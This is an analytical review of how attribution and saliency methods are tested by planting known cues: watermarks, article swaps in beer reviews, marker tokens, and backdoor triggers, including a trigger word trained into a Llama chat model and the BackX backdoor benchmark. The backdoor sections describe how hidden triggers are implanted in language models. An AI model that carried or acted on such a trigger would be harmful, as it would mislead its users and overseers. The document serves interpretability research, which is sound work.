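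If every photograph gets its own coin toss, copies cause no problem at r = 0.5. A network may memorize the label of a training photograph, but this doesn't help it predict the label of a copy in the test set, because that label is independent. Copies become a problem when they share a coin toss, which could happen if researchers relabel the photographs, then make cropped or mirrored versions, and then split the collection into training and test sets.

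A few copies could not explain a score of 95%. If 7% of the test photographs had copies in the training set with the same new label, a network that memorised the training set and ignored the artifact would have an expected accuracy of 53.5%. Copies therefore cast more doubt on conclusions drawn from scores just above the ceiling.

A more serious mistake is to process only the marked photographs. Suppose a programmer adds the watermark to each positive photograph and saves it as a new JPEG file, but leaves the negative photographs alone. JPEG compression discards some detail, so saving the file again leaves faint traces all over the picture. A network could then predict the labels perfectly from those traces without using the watermark. Its high accuracy would still show that it uses something the editing introduced, but researchers would be looking for it in the wrong place. The effective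 region would be the whole photograph rather than the watermark's rectangle, so a map that highlighted the whole photograph might be correct and still get a bad score.

Research on detecting AI-generated images shows how file format and compression can reveal a label. *AEROBLADE* (2024) reports an attempt to reproduce one detector's results in which the files derived from generated images were PNGs, a format that loses no detail, while those derived from real images were JPEGs. A detector could therefore have separated the two groups by file format alone. *Exploration of Reproducible Generated Image Detection* (2025) reports that a detector trained on compressed real images and their reconstructions came to rely entirely on compression artifacts. To prevent this, researchers can save both groups of photographs in the same way and check that each marked photograph differs from its original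 only within the intended region.

### What the saliency maps highlighted

Zhou and colleagues could now test saliency maps on networks that demonstrably used the artifacts. They call their experiments "unit tests", after the small checks that programmers run on software when they know what the result should be. They tested five attribution methods: the plain gradient, SHAP, SmoothGrad, GradCAM and LIME. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 50 noisy copies of the image. GradCAM builds a map from the responses of the network's internal filters. LIME divides the image into patches and estimates their importance by hiding them in different combinations.

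They scored each map by its attribution share, the fraction of all attribution that falls inside the joint effective region:

Attr% = (sum of |s| inside the region) / (sum of |s| over the whole image)

Here s is a pixel's score, and the vertical bars make negative scores count as positive. A random map's attribution share is about equal to the region's share of the image. At r = 0.5, only the artifact predicts the label, so Zhou and colleagues expected a share close to 100% regardless of the region's size. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* applies the same standard to its drawn shapes and counts any attribution to the uninformative background as an error.

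None of the five methods came consistently close to 100%. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image. LIME did worst, with 49%. Zhou and colleagues think this is because its patches failed to separate the artifact from its surroundings. The last column of the table, calculated from their averages, places each result on a scale from a random map (0%) to a perfect one (100%).

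| Method and artifact | Region's share of image | Attribution share | Distance from random to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, all artifacts | 40% | 69% | 48% |
| SHAP, watermark | 31% | 82% | 74% |
| SHAP, blurring | 36% | 47% | 17% |
| All five methods, watermark | 31% | 56% | 36% |
| All five methods, blurring | 36% | 45% | 14% |

The methods found watermarks most easily and blurring least easily. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because a watermark resembles an object, and image networks tend to learn to locate objects. This difference is a serious problem for a developer, who can't know whether an unknown artifact will look more like a watermark or like blurring.

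An attribution share of 100% is a demanding standard, however. The measure adds up scores over a large area, so many small scores outside the region can outweigh high scores inside it. When SHAP gives 82% to a region covering 31% of the image, the average pixel inside scores about ten times as much as the average pixel outside. A person viewing that map would probably notice the rectangle. A share of 99% would require a ratio of about 220. For blurring, SHAP's ratio was only about 1.6, so the rectangle would be much harder to notice.

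High accuracy also doesn't prove that the pixels outside the region have no influence. At r = 0.5 they can't predict the label by themselves, but they might still help the network read the artifact. They can also shift the network's output slightly without changing its answer, and a gradient correctly registers such shifts. Zhou and colleagues accept that an imperfect network may be "distracted" by other features, but argue that this accounts for at most 5% of answers and that users mainly need to know where the accuracy comes from. Their results therefore show that the maps are a poor guide to the source of the accuracy, but are weaker evidence that the methods miscalculate what they are designed to measure.

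The lesion network gives a similar result with a different kind of cue. Its answers followed the colourful patch on nearly every image, but when the benign images had the patches, Hesse and colleagues found only 40% of the attribution inside them.

### Highlighting something that isn't there

The attribution share was slightly higher for photographs with an artifact (59%) than for those without one (56%). Zhou and colleagues suggest that the networks detect the artifact when it is present and otherwise output "negative" by default. Methods such as LIME can measure the effect of hiding an artifact, but they can't easily add one to a photograph that lacks it.

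Hesse and colleagues studied this problem in a much simpler network. It sorted images by whether they contained a green pixel, and every image also had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours. The other colours raised the network's output for "no green pixel", and green lowered it. On an image without green, the attribution method they used highlighted only the other colours. It did not show that the answer depended on the absence of green, because there was no green pixel to score.

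Their solution is to explain the same output on an image from the other class. When they explained the "no green pixel" output on an image that contained a green pixel, that pixel received a negative score. In the bird experiments, the equivalent would be to explain the "negative" output on a photograph with a watermark.

Hesse and colleagues trained another network on the lesion images, with a penalty for attributing "benign" to the patch. The attribution share inside the patches fell to 8%, and the network seemed to have stopped using them. But its accuracy on malignant lesions was 88% without patches and 17% with them. Despite the low attribution share, the network still relied heavily on the cue, using the absence of a patch as evidence that a lesion was malignant.

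The difference between the two classes may reflect a more general effect. In *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025) planted a pattern in noisy series of measurements. Both classes contained the pattern, but in one class it was twice as strong or twice as long. In seven of eight datasets, the attribution scores located the pattern better in that class. An unmarked photograph is the extreme case, because the cue has no strength. An average over both classes can therefore hide a method's poor performance on one of them. Zhou and colleagues reported the classes separately.

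### Following the maps during training

The second experiment used the same set-up but examined each network at several points during training. As test accuracy rises, a network must be following the artifact on more photographs. At r = 0.5, an accuracy of 60% means that the share of photographs on which the network follows the artifact is 20 percentage points larger than the share on which it reverses the artifact. At 95% accuracy, the difference is 90 points. The attribution share should therefore rise during training, even if a method never gets close to 100%.

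SHAP showed the clearest and most consistent rise, but only for watermarks. For the other combinations of method and artifact, the rise was slight or the results were too noisy to show a clear trend. A weak or unclear rise is harder to explain away than a low attribution share, because small scores scattered over the rest of the image could keep the share low without necessarily stopping it from rising.

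A flat trend has one innocent explanation. Accuracy measures only how often the network's answers are right, whereas attribution methods explain the numerical output behind those answers. Early in training, the output might already respond strongly to the artifact but stay on the same side of the threshold between the two labels for nearly every photograph. Accuracy would then be about 50%, even though a correct map would already highlight the artifact. To check for this, one could run each photograph with and without the artifact at every stage of training and record the change in output as well as the answer.

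## Beer reviews with random labels: a cue repeated many times in one text

Zhou and colleagues also applied label reassignment to text, where a cue can appear many times in one example, whereas each bird photograph had at most one watermark. They took 12,000 beer reviews from the BeerAdvocate collection and randomly labeled each one positive or negative. They used 10,000 reviews for training, 1,000 for validation and 1,000 for testing. In reviews labeled positive, they changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the", and in reviews labeled negative, they changed every article to "a". Here is the change on an invented sentence.

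| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | The brewer poured a glass and an old friend tried the stout. |
| New label positive | The brewer poured the glass and the old friend tried the stout. |
| New label negative | A brewer poured a glass and a old friend tried a stout. |

Praise for the beer no longer predicts the label, so the content-only ceiling p* is 50%. The joint effective region consists of all the article positions, which make up 7.9% of the words.

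The networks Zhou and colleagues trained on such reviews were more than 97% accurate. By the same reasoning as for the birds, a network with an expected accuracy of 97% would change its answer on at least 94% of reviews if we swapped every "the" for "a", or every "a" for "the".

### One article is enough

That swap changes all the articles together, but any one of them reveals the label, so a network may use just one. High accuracy therefore proves only that the network uses at least one article.

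The table shows three toy networks reading a review with three articles. All three networks would be right on every review.

| How the network decides | Change only the first article | Change only the second | Change only the third | Change all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the first article | new answer | same answer | same answer | new answer |
| By the last article | same answer | same answer | new answer | new answer |
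| By the most common article | same answer | same answer | same answer | new answer |

A faithful explanation of the network that uses only the first article should give that article all the importance. For the network that uses the most common article, a method that changes one word at a time would give every article a score of zero, even though the network uses only the articles. SHAP evaluates words in different combinations, so it would give the three articles equal shares. This is right for this network but wrong for the other two, and accuracy doesn't distinguish the three networks.

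This redundancy also defeats tests that remove the highest-scoring words and retrain the network. Madsen, Meade and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Faithfulness of Importance Measures in NLP*, point out that a faithful method wouldn't highlight copies that the network ignores. The retrained network can then use one of those copies, so its accuracy stays high and the removed word wrongly appears unimportant.

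Their remedy is to remove some words, retrain, compute new scores from the retrained network, and repeat. On artificial data with 16 features, four of which carried the same signal, this procedure did exactly as well as removing those four first, while the ordinary test did worse. On medical notes about diabetes, which contain many redundancies, only the repeated version showed that gradients pick out words that matter. However, after the first round the scores come from a different network, so the test measures how well a method finds useful words over a series of networks, which is not quite the same as how well it explains the original one.

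### Where the attention went

Zhou and colleagues first tested attention, a component of many language networks that people often read as an explanation. Their network turns each word into a vector, or list of numbers. An LSTM, a kind of network that processes text word by word, then reads the review in both directions and gives each word a new vector that also reflects the surrounding words. Attention assigns each new vector a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The network then classifies the weighted sum of these vectors.

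If attention measures importance, nearly all of it should fall on the articles. They received 8.6% of it, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Repetition of the cue doesn't explain this low share, because a network that relies on a single article could still put all its attention on that article.

A harder design tests whether attention can distinguish informative articles from uninformative ones. Zhou and colleagues split each review at its midpoint. In their CN dataset, the articles in the first half match the label. For the second half, they draw "a" or "the" at random and use it for every article there. If the label is positive and the draw is "a", the invented sentence becomes "The brewer poured the glass and a old friend tried a stout." The NC dataset reverses the two halves. A network that used only the half with random articles would be right half the time. The networks'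 accuracy was above 97%, which shows that they could tell the halves apart.

The first CN network put almost all its attention on the informative articles. To see whether this would happen again, Zhou and colleagues trained each kind of network ten more times. The table gives the results over all 11 runs.

| Words | Share of all words | Mean share of attention | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
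| Simple design, articles | 7.9% | 10.3% | 2.4 |
| CN, informative articles | 4.1% | 15.9% | 25.7 |
| CN, uninformative articles | 3.8% | 5.9% | 4.0 |
| NC, informative articles | 3.8% | 12.0% | 8.4 |
| NC, uninformative articles | 4.1% | 12.6% | 9.3 |

The average for informative articles in CN is misleading, because a mean of 15.9% with such a large standard deviation is about what one run at 95% and ten runs near 8% would produce. A researcher who had stopped after the first run would have concluded that attention works very well. In NC, both the uninformative and the informative articles received a share of attention about three times their share of the words. Every run was more than 97% accurate, so accuracy did not reveal these differences.

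The LSTM partly explains this, because it makes each word's vector reflect the surrounding words. The vector for "brewer" can record that the previous word was "the", so the network can attend to "brewer" while relying entirely on the article. The attention weights still correctly describe how the network combines its vectors, but they don't reliably show which words its predictions depend on.

Attention weights can also carry information themselves. In *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?*, Bai, Liang and colleagues (2020) trained networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative. They added four tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", to every review and restricted attention to these tokens and the review's first five words. Because the added tokens appeared in every review, their presence couldn't predict the label. Yet on the training data, one version of the network put 68% of its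 attention on "A" in positive reviews and 93% on the other three in negative ones. The component that assigned the weights had access to the whole review, so it could encode the label in its choice of token. Something similar may explain the attention on uninformative articles in the beer reviews, but Zhou and colleagues didn't test for it.

### Selecting words before classifying

Rationale models seem to avoid this gap between weights and words. A selector picks words from the text, called the rationale, and a classifier receives only those words. Zhou and colleagues tested two versions. One trains the selector by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each selection that depends on the classifier's success. The other replaces the yes-or-no choice for each word with a continuous approximation, so that ordinary gradient-based training works.

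A selector that picks the whole review includes every article, so Zhou and colleagues measure both precision, the share of selected words that are informative articles, and recall, the share of informative articles that are selected. The invented sentence has 12 words, four of them articles. In the simple design, selecting only the first article gives a precision of 100% and a recall of 25%, while selecting everything gives a precision of 33% and a recall of 100%.

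Precision is still a fair measure when the cue is redundant, because words that don't predict the label can't be the source of the accuracy. Requiring full recall is unfair, because if the classifier received only one of four articles, a recall of 25% accurately describes what it used. The attribution share of all the articles together is also still usable, since it doesn't depend on how a method divides importance among them.

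Zhou and colleagues similarly consider it necessary for a rationale to include at least one article, since otherwise it would mislead, but only desirable for it to include as many as possible. Full recall is the right standard for finding every trace of an artifact in the data, but not for judging whether an explanation describes what a particular model used.

Precision and recall also depend on how many words a model is trained to select. In the simple design, Zhou and colleagues set this target between 7% and 15% of the words. Since 7.9% of words are articles, a model that selects 15% can't have a precision above 53%, and one that selects 7% can't have a recall above 89%. All the models but one came close to the best possible values. The exception, a continuous model with the lowest target, usually selected the first few words of a review, whatever they were, along with some articles. Its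 accuracy was still above 97%, because a single article is enough to predict the label.

On CN and NC, with targets from 3% to 9%, the rationales consisted almost entirely of articles, but some of these were uninformative. The higher targets force a model to select some words that don't predict the label, but they don't explain why the models trained by reinforcement learning selected uninformative articles while leaving out informative ones. Zhou and colleagues suggest this happened because this kind of training is known to be difficult. They consider an uninformative article more misleading than another useless word, because it suggests to a reader that it affected the prediction.

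They assume that the classifier ignores the uninformative articles. This is plausible, but accuracy alone doesn't establish it, because a selector can signal the label much as attention can. *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes how. If the selector tends to pick full stops from positive reviews and commas from negative ones, the classifier can learn that a full stop means "positive", although both kinds of review contain both marks. A rationale model could therefore reach 97% accuracy without selecting any informative articles.

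Random labels make it possible to check whether the selection of a rationale signals the label. If it doesn't, and the rationale contains no informative article, the classifier can only guess and will be wrong half the time. A model with 97% accuracy can therefore have such rationales for at most 6% of reviews. A larger share would show that the selection signals the label. Zhou and colleagues mention the concern that rationales can hide information this way, but report that they didn't find this in their experiments.

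The evidence from reviews with their real labels is mixed. Liu and colleagues trained a classifier on a randomly selected tenth of the words in each beer review. It was about 95% accurate on the training reviews but much less accurate on new ones. They attribute this gap to accidental patterns that the selection creates. Memorisation seems a simpler explanation, because they had not trained the selector to help with prediction, so nothing in its training would have made its selections indicate the label.

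Their other experiment is more convincing. They trained another selector to pick words that would make the classifier give the wrong answer, and it succeeded very often. When they also trained the classifier to treat those words as uninformative, the selector's success rate fell to around 50%. But a favourable review can contain real criticism, so some of the wrong answers may have been justified. The simple design with articles would remove this doubt, because no article in a review contradicts its label.

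### Tests on later models

The beer experiments used small recurrent networks, while most current language models are transformers. A transformer has many sets of attention weights, and Madsen and colleagues note that there is no single established way to turn them into one score per word. The 8.6% figure therefore can't be carried over to transformers.

A later experiment shows that the LSTM is not the only reason for attention's inconsistency. In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) built artificial examples of 250 separate items each. In their simplest task, an example is positive if it contains at least one positive item. Positive examples contain about 125 positive items, so the cue is even more redundant than in a beer review. The network processes each item separately before attention combines them, so an item's vector contains no information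 about its neighbours.

On one version of this task, every network of the five best designs reached 100% validation accuracy. Haab and colleagues used AUC (0.5 is guessing) to measure how well attention separated positive items from the others. For one design, the AUCs of the best and worst runs differed by 0.74. In a harder task, where an example had to contain two kinds of item, averaging the attention of 20 networks with different designs reduced the share of cases with poor attention (an AUC of 0.65 or less) from 69.3% to 15.3%.

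Because the cue is repeated, a network can rely on only a few of the positive items, which lowers its AUC. But this can't explain all the poor scores. Some networks spread their attention almost evenly over most items and singled out a small group that was not always positive.

Ruggeri and Signorelli (2024), in *Interlocking-free Selective Rationalization Through Genetic-based Learning*, tried to remove the redundancy. They generated random strings of 20 characters, each containing one of three patterns ("aba", "baa" or "abc") that determined its label. They also added fragments of the other patterns, so that a model would need all three characters of the right one and it would be fair to expect full recall.

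Four earlier rationale models classified these strings almost perfectly, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 99%. But their F1 scores for selecting the right characters were only 50–66%. They selected about three characters per string, which was the right number, so between a third and a half of their selections were wrong.

Ruggeri and Signorelli's own model did better, with an F1 score of 76% for selection and 99% for classification. But it selected only 2.3 characters per string on average. Either the classifier didn't always need all three characters in the pattern, or the selector was signalling the label through which characters it selected. The high accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the classifier used the whole pattern, even though the data was designed to require it.

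These tests also used small networks, and a larger one doesn't necessarily select words better. When Liu and colleagues replaced a small recurrent network with BERT, a pretrained transformer, one rationale model's F1 score on reviews of a beer's appearance fell from 50.8% to 26.4%. That score measures how well the selected words match those marked by human annotators, so it is weaker evidence than a planted cue would give.

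Inserting the cue only once avoids redundancy more directly. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) does this with marker tokens.

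## Relabelling only part of the data: marker tokens and trigger patches

Every label in the beer reviews was random, so nothing of the original task remained. But developers usually worry about a network that does a real task and takes a shortcut on some inputs. Bastings and colleagues imitated this by keeping the original texts with their labels and adding relabelled examples. Their networks had to classify a film review by its content, unless it contained certain invented tokens, which then determined the label.

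### Three rules for invented tokens

To make a synthetic example, Bastings and colleagues draw a real text at random, choose a new label at random and insert tokens that indicate this label. The tokens occur nowhere in the original data, so no original example pairs them with a different label. The synthetic examples make the dataset 20% larger, so they are a sixth of the enlarged dataset.

The table applies their three rules to an invented review. The names "zeroa" and "onea" come from a blog post by two of the researchers, Filippova and Ebert (2022), and "contexta" stands for a third token.

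| Rule | What decides the label | Labeled negative | Labeled positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single token | Whether "zeroa" or "onea" is present | a charming zeroa fun film | a charming onea fun film |
| Token in context | The same, but only if "contexta" is also present | a contexta charming zeroa fun film | a charming onea fun contexta film |
| Ordered pair | Whether "zeroa" or "onea" comes first | a charming zeroa fun onea film | a charming onea fun zeroa film |

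The two-token rules imitate shortcuts that networks use on real reviews. BERT models trained on film reviews learn to rely on ratings such as "3 out of 10", in which the "3" means nothing without the other words.

For these two rules, Bastings and colleagues also inserted a single token into some of the original texts and kept the original label. Under the ordered-pair rule, "a charming zeroa fun film" stays positive. A network that reacts to "zeroa" by itself will misclassify such texts during training.

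### What the two checks establish

Because the new label is random, about half of the synthetic examples keep their original label. Roughly 11 in 12 texts in the whole enlarged dataset therefore keep their label, so the preservation rate r is about 0.92. High accuracy on this mixture would prove little about whether a model uses the tokens. BERT scores 93% on one of the original collections, so a version that ignored the tokens would still score about 86% on the mixture.

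Bastings and colleagues therefore tested the networks on synthetic texts alone, where r is 0.5. Across nine combinations of dataset and rule, the lowest accuracy was 99.7% for BERT and 99.8% for an LSTM. By the same reasoning as for the bird photographs, changing the tokens to indicate the other label must change the network's answer on at least 99.4% of these texts. The networks also learned the original task, since their accuracy on unmodified texts was at most 0.6 percentage points below that of networks trained without synthetic examples.

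The same figure shows that the content rarely, if ever, outweighs the tokens. The tokens contradict the content in half of the synthetic texts. Even if all the errors fell in that half, the networks would follow the tokens there at least 99.4% of the time.

As a second check, Bastings and colleagues ran networks trained only on the original data on the same synthetic texts. These scored 50%, which confirms that judging the content doesn't help to predict the new labels. This check would expose a programming error that let the old labels through, but not an unintended trace of the editing, such as an extra space that appears with only one of the labels, because a network trained on the original data never learned to use such a trace. A stricter check would delete the tokens from the synthetic examples and train a new network on what remains. If it scored above 50% on new examples, something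 besides the tokens would be revealing the label.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that this protocol is valuable because it gives a controlled ground truth about what a model relies on, which human highlighting of important words can't supply. Filippova and Ebert's blog post goes further, describing the importance of the tokens as "known with certainty". This is nearly right for the single-token rule. For the other two rules, the checks show that the tokens together decide the answer, but not how much each one matters.

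### Gradients that work on one network and fail on another

Bastings and colleagues used three datasets. SST-2 contains sentences of about 20 tokens from film reviews, and IMDB contains film reviews about ten times as long. The third contains Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic.

They scored the attribution methods by precision. With one planted token, precision is the share of texts in which that token has the highest score. With two, it is the average share of the two highest-scoring tokens that were planted. They also reported the mean rank, which is how far down the list of tokens, sorted by score, one must go on average to find every planted token.

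Both networks represent each token as a vector, so a gradient gives many numbers per token, which a researcher must combine into one. One option is the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares, which ignores their signs. Another, gradient times input, multiplies each number by the matching number in the token's vector and adds up the results. The table gives the range of precision across the three collections.

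| Method and network | Single token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient L2 norm, BERT | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Gradient L2 norm, LSTM | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Gradient times input, BERT | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Gradient times input, LSTM | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |

The L2 norm was the best method for BERT, although some researchers had dismissed it because it can't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. It did much worse on the LSTM, while gradient times input did well on the LSTM and badly on BERT. A developer who chose a method by its results on one network could therefore pick a poor one for another.

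Small choices within a method also mattered. Averaging the gradient's numbers instead of taking their L2 norm cut BERT's precision to between 0.34 and 0.46, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why an earlier study found planted tokens in SST-2 only 12–13% of the time.

Integrated gradients, another common method, averages the gradient over a series of steps between an uninformative input, called the baseline, and the real text. On BERT with the ordered pair in SST-2, its precision was 0.71 with a baseline of mask tokens, 0.31 with zeros and 0.14 with padding. Taking 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. LIME's precision also depended on what replaced the hidden words. On BERT with the token-in-context rule in SST-2, it was 0.88 with the token for unknown words and 0.62 with the mask token.

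These results come from one training run per combination. In the beer reviews, attention identified the informative articles in one run but not in most others, so a single run can be misleading. The contrast between BERT and the LSTM is fairly convincing, because gradient times input did at least as well as the L2 norm on the LSTM in all nine combinations, while the L2 norm did better on BERT in eight of the nine. A difference of a few hundredths in a single combination is much weaker evidence.

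### Did the network use both tokens?

On the LSTM, the L2 norm's precision for the two-token rules was between 0.50 and 0.56 on every collection. A method gets 0.5 if it always finds one of the two tokens and never finds the other. One token was at the top of the list and the other far down, which Bastings and colleagues describe as a weakness of the L2 norm. But a perfect method would produce the same pattern if the network used only one of the tokens.

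They don't discuss this possibility, and their checks can't rule it out, because every text in the synthetic test sets contains the complete rule. Under the token-in-context rule, every text contains "contexta", so a network that ignored it would still score 100%. Under the ordered-pair rule, a network could follow whichever token comes first and ignore the other. The table shows how two toy networks would label a favourable review under the token-in-context rule.

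| Tokens in the favourable review | Correct label | Network that uses both tokens | Network that ignores "contexta" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | positive | positive | positive |
| "zeroa" and "contexta" | negative | negative | negative |
| "zeroa" alone | positive | positive | negative |

Only the last row distinguishes the networks. The training data included texts like this, with only one of the two tokens, which should have taught the networks to use both. But neither the original nor the synthetic test sets included any such texts. A network may also have memorised the ones in the training data as exceptions.

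On the same LSTMs, LIME, which hides words and measures the effect on the output, reached a precision of 0.96 on the Wikipedia comments with the token-in-context rule. If a method's precision on a two-token rule is P, both tokens must fill the top two places in at least 2P − 1 of the texts, so LIME ranked both tokens at the top in at least 92% of the comments. This would be hard to explain if the LSTM ignored "contexta", so the L2 norm's precision of 0.54 there is mostly due to the method rather than the LSTM.

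On IMDB with the same rule, the best precision of any method was 0.73, which guarantees only that both tokens ranked at the top in at least 46% of reviews. This may be because every method struggled with such long texts or because the LSTM often used only one token, but the published results don't show which.

For BERT, the uncertainty could reverse the ranking of the L2 norm and LIME. On the Wikipedia comments with the token-in-context rule, the L2 norm scored 0.99, but LIME never scored above 0.59. If BERT used both tokens, LIME missed one of them. If BERT usually ignored "contexta", LIME was right to rank it low, and the L2 norm got its almost perfect score by ranking it too high.

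LIME could also score low because hiding a token may barely change the output when the tokens and the content indicate the same label. Bastings and colleagues repeated their experiments on texts whose tokens always contradicted the original label and got very similar results, so this agreement is probably not the main reason. But these texts also contained the complete rule. The missing test is to delete one token from each of them and see whether the network returns to the label it gave before any tokens were inserted.

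Writing a network's weights by hand avoids the problem, because the researchers then know what it computes. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) built a network that outputs "true" only if all its inputs are true. In that case every input is equally necessary, so they expect a method to give each an equal share of the credit. Integrated gradients matched the expected scores exactly. Gradient times input had a mean squared error of 0.094, and KernelSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP, had one of 0.355. These errors can't be explained by the network having learned something else. However, the network had only ten inputs, and integrated gradients was far from perfect on BERT, so success on a tiny network doesn't guarantee success on a large one.

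### Editing the cue and watching the answer

In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) edit out naturally occurring cues to test directly whether a network relies on them. They studied MNLI, a set of sentence pairs in which the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The odds that a pair is a contradiction are 2.86 times as high when it contains "never". They point out that this correlation doesn't establish whether a network trained on the pairs uses the word.

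A language model therefore edits each cue out of sample texts while trying to preserve the meaning. A program checks that the cue is gone, and another language model checks that the meaning is the same. Ravuru and Srivastava count the cue as used by the network if the network's probability for the associated label then falls reliably. They confirmed nine of ten cues for BERT but only six for RoBERTa, a similar network trained on the same pairs. On film reviews, they found cues that predicted the label but none that the network used.

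Rewriting a sentence to remove a naturally occurring cue such as "never" may change other words too. Planted tokens are much easier to remove, because deleting them restores the original text.

A planted cue can also consist of ordinary words. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, think that earlier studies with planted tokens cover only extreme cases, where the cue has an overwhelming effect. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, to classify IMDB reviews as positive or negative. In about 0.3% of the training reviews, they replaced an actor's name with one of two chosen names, one used only in positive reviews and the other only in negative ones. They did not change the labels.

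They then swapped the names in test reviews.

| Test reviews | Accuracy with the original name | With the name from positive reviews | With the name from negative reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84.1% | 96.8% | 54.3% |
| Negative | 69.9% | 33.4% | 87.4% |

Swapping one chosen name for the other must therefore change the answer on at least 42% of positive reviews and 54% of negative ones. On some of the remaining reviews, the network may give the same answer with either name. A correct explanation could then rank the name below the rest of the text, so a test that always requires the name to rank first would be unfair. The near-perfect accuracy on marker tokens avoids this problem but makes the setup less realistic. Eshuijs and colleagues could also get close to it. When 1% of the training reviews contained a chosen name, the network misclassified every review with the contradictory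 name.

To compare attribution methods, they inserted either a chosen name or a random one into the same review and measured how well each method's scores distinguished the two. LIME and their own method did better than integrated gradients. Their method scores words through the attention heads (the separate sets of attention weights in a transformer) that most affect the label. They designed it after studying how GPT-2 processes these names, which may have given it an advantage in this test.

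### A trigger word in a chat model

Lee and colleagues tested a planted word in a larger model than GPT-2 or BERT: Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a chat model with about a billion parameters. They trained it to give one fixed reply whenever a rare trigger word appears in a prompt and to answer normally otherwise. This is partial relabelling with replies instead of labels, since the trigger word alone determines whether a prompt gets its usual answer or the fixed reply.

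Two versions of the model both gave the fixed reply to the trigger word every time. The second, which was trained more aggressively, solved only 8% of school mathematics problems correctly, compared with about 50% for the first. The table shows how strongly five attribution methods highlighted the trigger word relative to the rest of the prompt, where 1 is the best score.

| Method | Version that kept its abilities | Version trained more aggressively |
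|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation (deletes one part of the prompt at a time) | 0.078 | 1.000 |
| Shapley value sampling (a slower approximation of SHAP) | 0.057 | 0.669 |
| LIME | 0.018 | 0.367 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.013 | 0.135 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.006 | 0.040 |

Both versions respond perfectly to the trigger, and the methods rank in the same order in both columns, but the scores are very different. We therefore can't predict from perfect accuracy what score a good method should get. The scores may differ because the other words in the prompt still shift the first version's output slightly, and many small scores add up over a long prompt. A ranking measure such as precision would be less affected by this.

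The version with the clearest results had also lost most of its mathematical ability. This defeats the purpose of partial relabelling, which is to study a cue in a network that still does its original task.

*When Explanations Betray Backdoors* (2026) plants triggers in larger text classifiers, built on two models with about seven billion parameters, to study whether explanations can reveal the trigger. But nobody seems to have repeated the token-in-context and ordered-pair experiments on a large language model, so it remains unknown whether the L2 norm's success with two tokens on BERT extends to current models.

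### Restoring a photograph pixel by pixel

In *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) apply partial relabelling to images in a benchmark called BackX. They put a watermark on some of the training images and relabel all of these with a single target label. The other images keep their true labels, so the network must learn the ordinary classes as well as the watermark.

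All the marked images have the same label, so a network that always gave the target label would classify every one correctly. High accuracy on marked images therefore doesn't prove that the network relies on the watermark unless it classifies the same images differently without it. The table gives results with and without a half-transparent watermark, and includes a network trained only on clean images for comparison. GTSRB is a collection of photographs of German traffic signs.

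| Collection | Clean images correct, ordinary network | Clean images correct, BackX network | Marked images given the target label, ordinary network | Marked images given the target label, BackX network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 92.8% | 0.8% | 100% |
| GTSRB | 97.3% | 97.0% | 0.1% | 100% |
| ImageNet | 72.4% | 71.7% | 0.0% | 99.8% |

The watermark thus changes the BackX network's answer on the great majority of images, and it has this effect only because of the training.

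Yang and colleagues propose four criteria for a reliable test of attribution methods.

- *Functional mapping invariance:* the test doesn't alter the network. Retraining it after removing pixels fails this criterion, because the new network may work differently.
- *Input distribution invariance:* the test images resemble the training images. Deletion tests that paint pixels black fail here.
- *Attribution verifiability:* there is a ground truth to compare the attribution map with.
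- *Metric sensitivity:* the score changes when the map does. A score that only counts how much of a map falls inside a box ignores changes within the box.

BackX's designers award one point for each criterion a test meets and half a point for each it partly meets. They rate their own benchmark 3.5 out of 4 and earlier tests between 2 and 3, and they acknowledge that the criteria don't guarantee reliability.

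Their main test starts with a marked image and an attribution map for the target label. They replace the highest-scoring pixels with the corresponding pixels from the clean original, then run the same network on the result. If those pixels cover the part of the watermark that the network uses, the prediction should change from the target label back to the original answer. The test is possible because the researchers added the watermark themselves, so they have both versions of every image.

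They measure the effect in three ways. The simplest is how often the network still gives the target label after the restoration. Another, trigger recall, is the share of the watermark's pixels that are among the highest-scoring ones. The third uses the network's numerical output. Let f(x) be its output for the target label on the clean image, f(x̃) on the marked image and f(x̂) on the partly restored one. The share of the watermark's effect that remains is

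(f(x̂) − f(x)) / (f(x̃) − f(x))

If the output for the target label is 2 on the clean image, 10 on the marked one and 4 after the restoration, a quarter of the effect remains. Yang and colleagues also calculate how much the output for the original label recovers, and combine the two measures. A map therefore scores worse if it lowers the output for the target label without restoring the original answer.

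BackX's test improves on the joint effective region because it can expose a map that highlights a part of the watermark the network doesn't use. Restoring that part would leave the network's answer unchanged. The test is less informative about the rest of the image. The clean and marked versions are identical outside the watermark, so restoring pixels there has no effect. A map that wrongly highlights the background scores worse only because those pixels are restored in place of watermark pixels.

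The partly restored images may also be less ordinary than Yang and colleagues suggest when they argue that each one lies between two familiar images and differs only slightly from both. They trained the network to change its output in response to a small difference in pixels, so even half a watermark might be quite unfamiliar to the network. Trigger recall avoids this problem because it doesn't require edited images.

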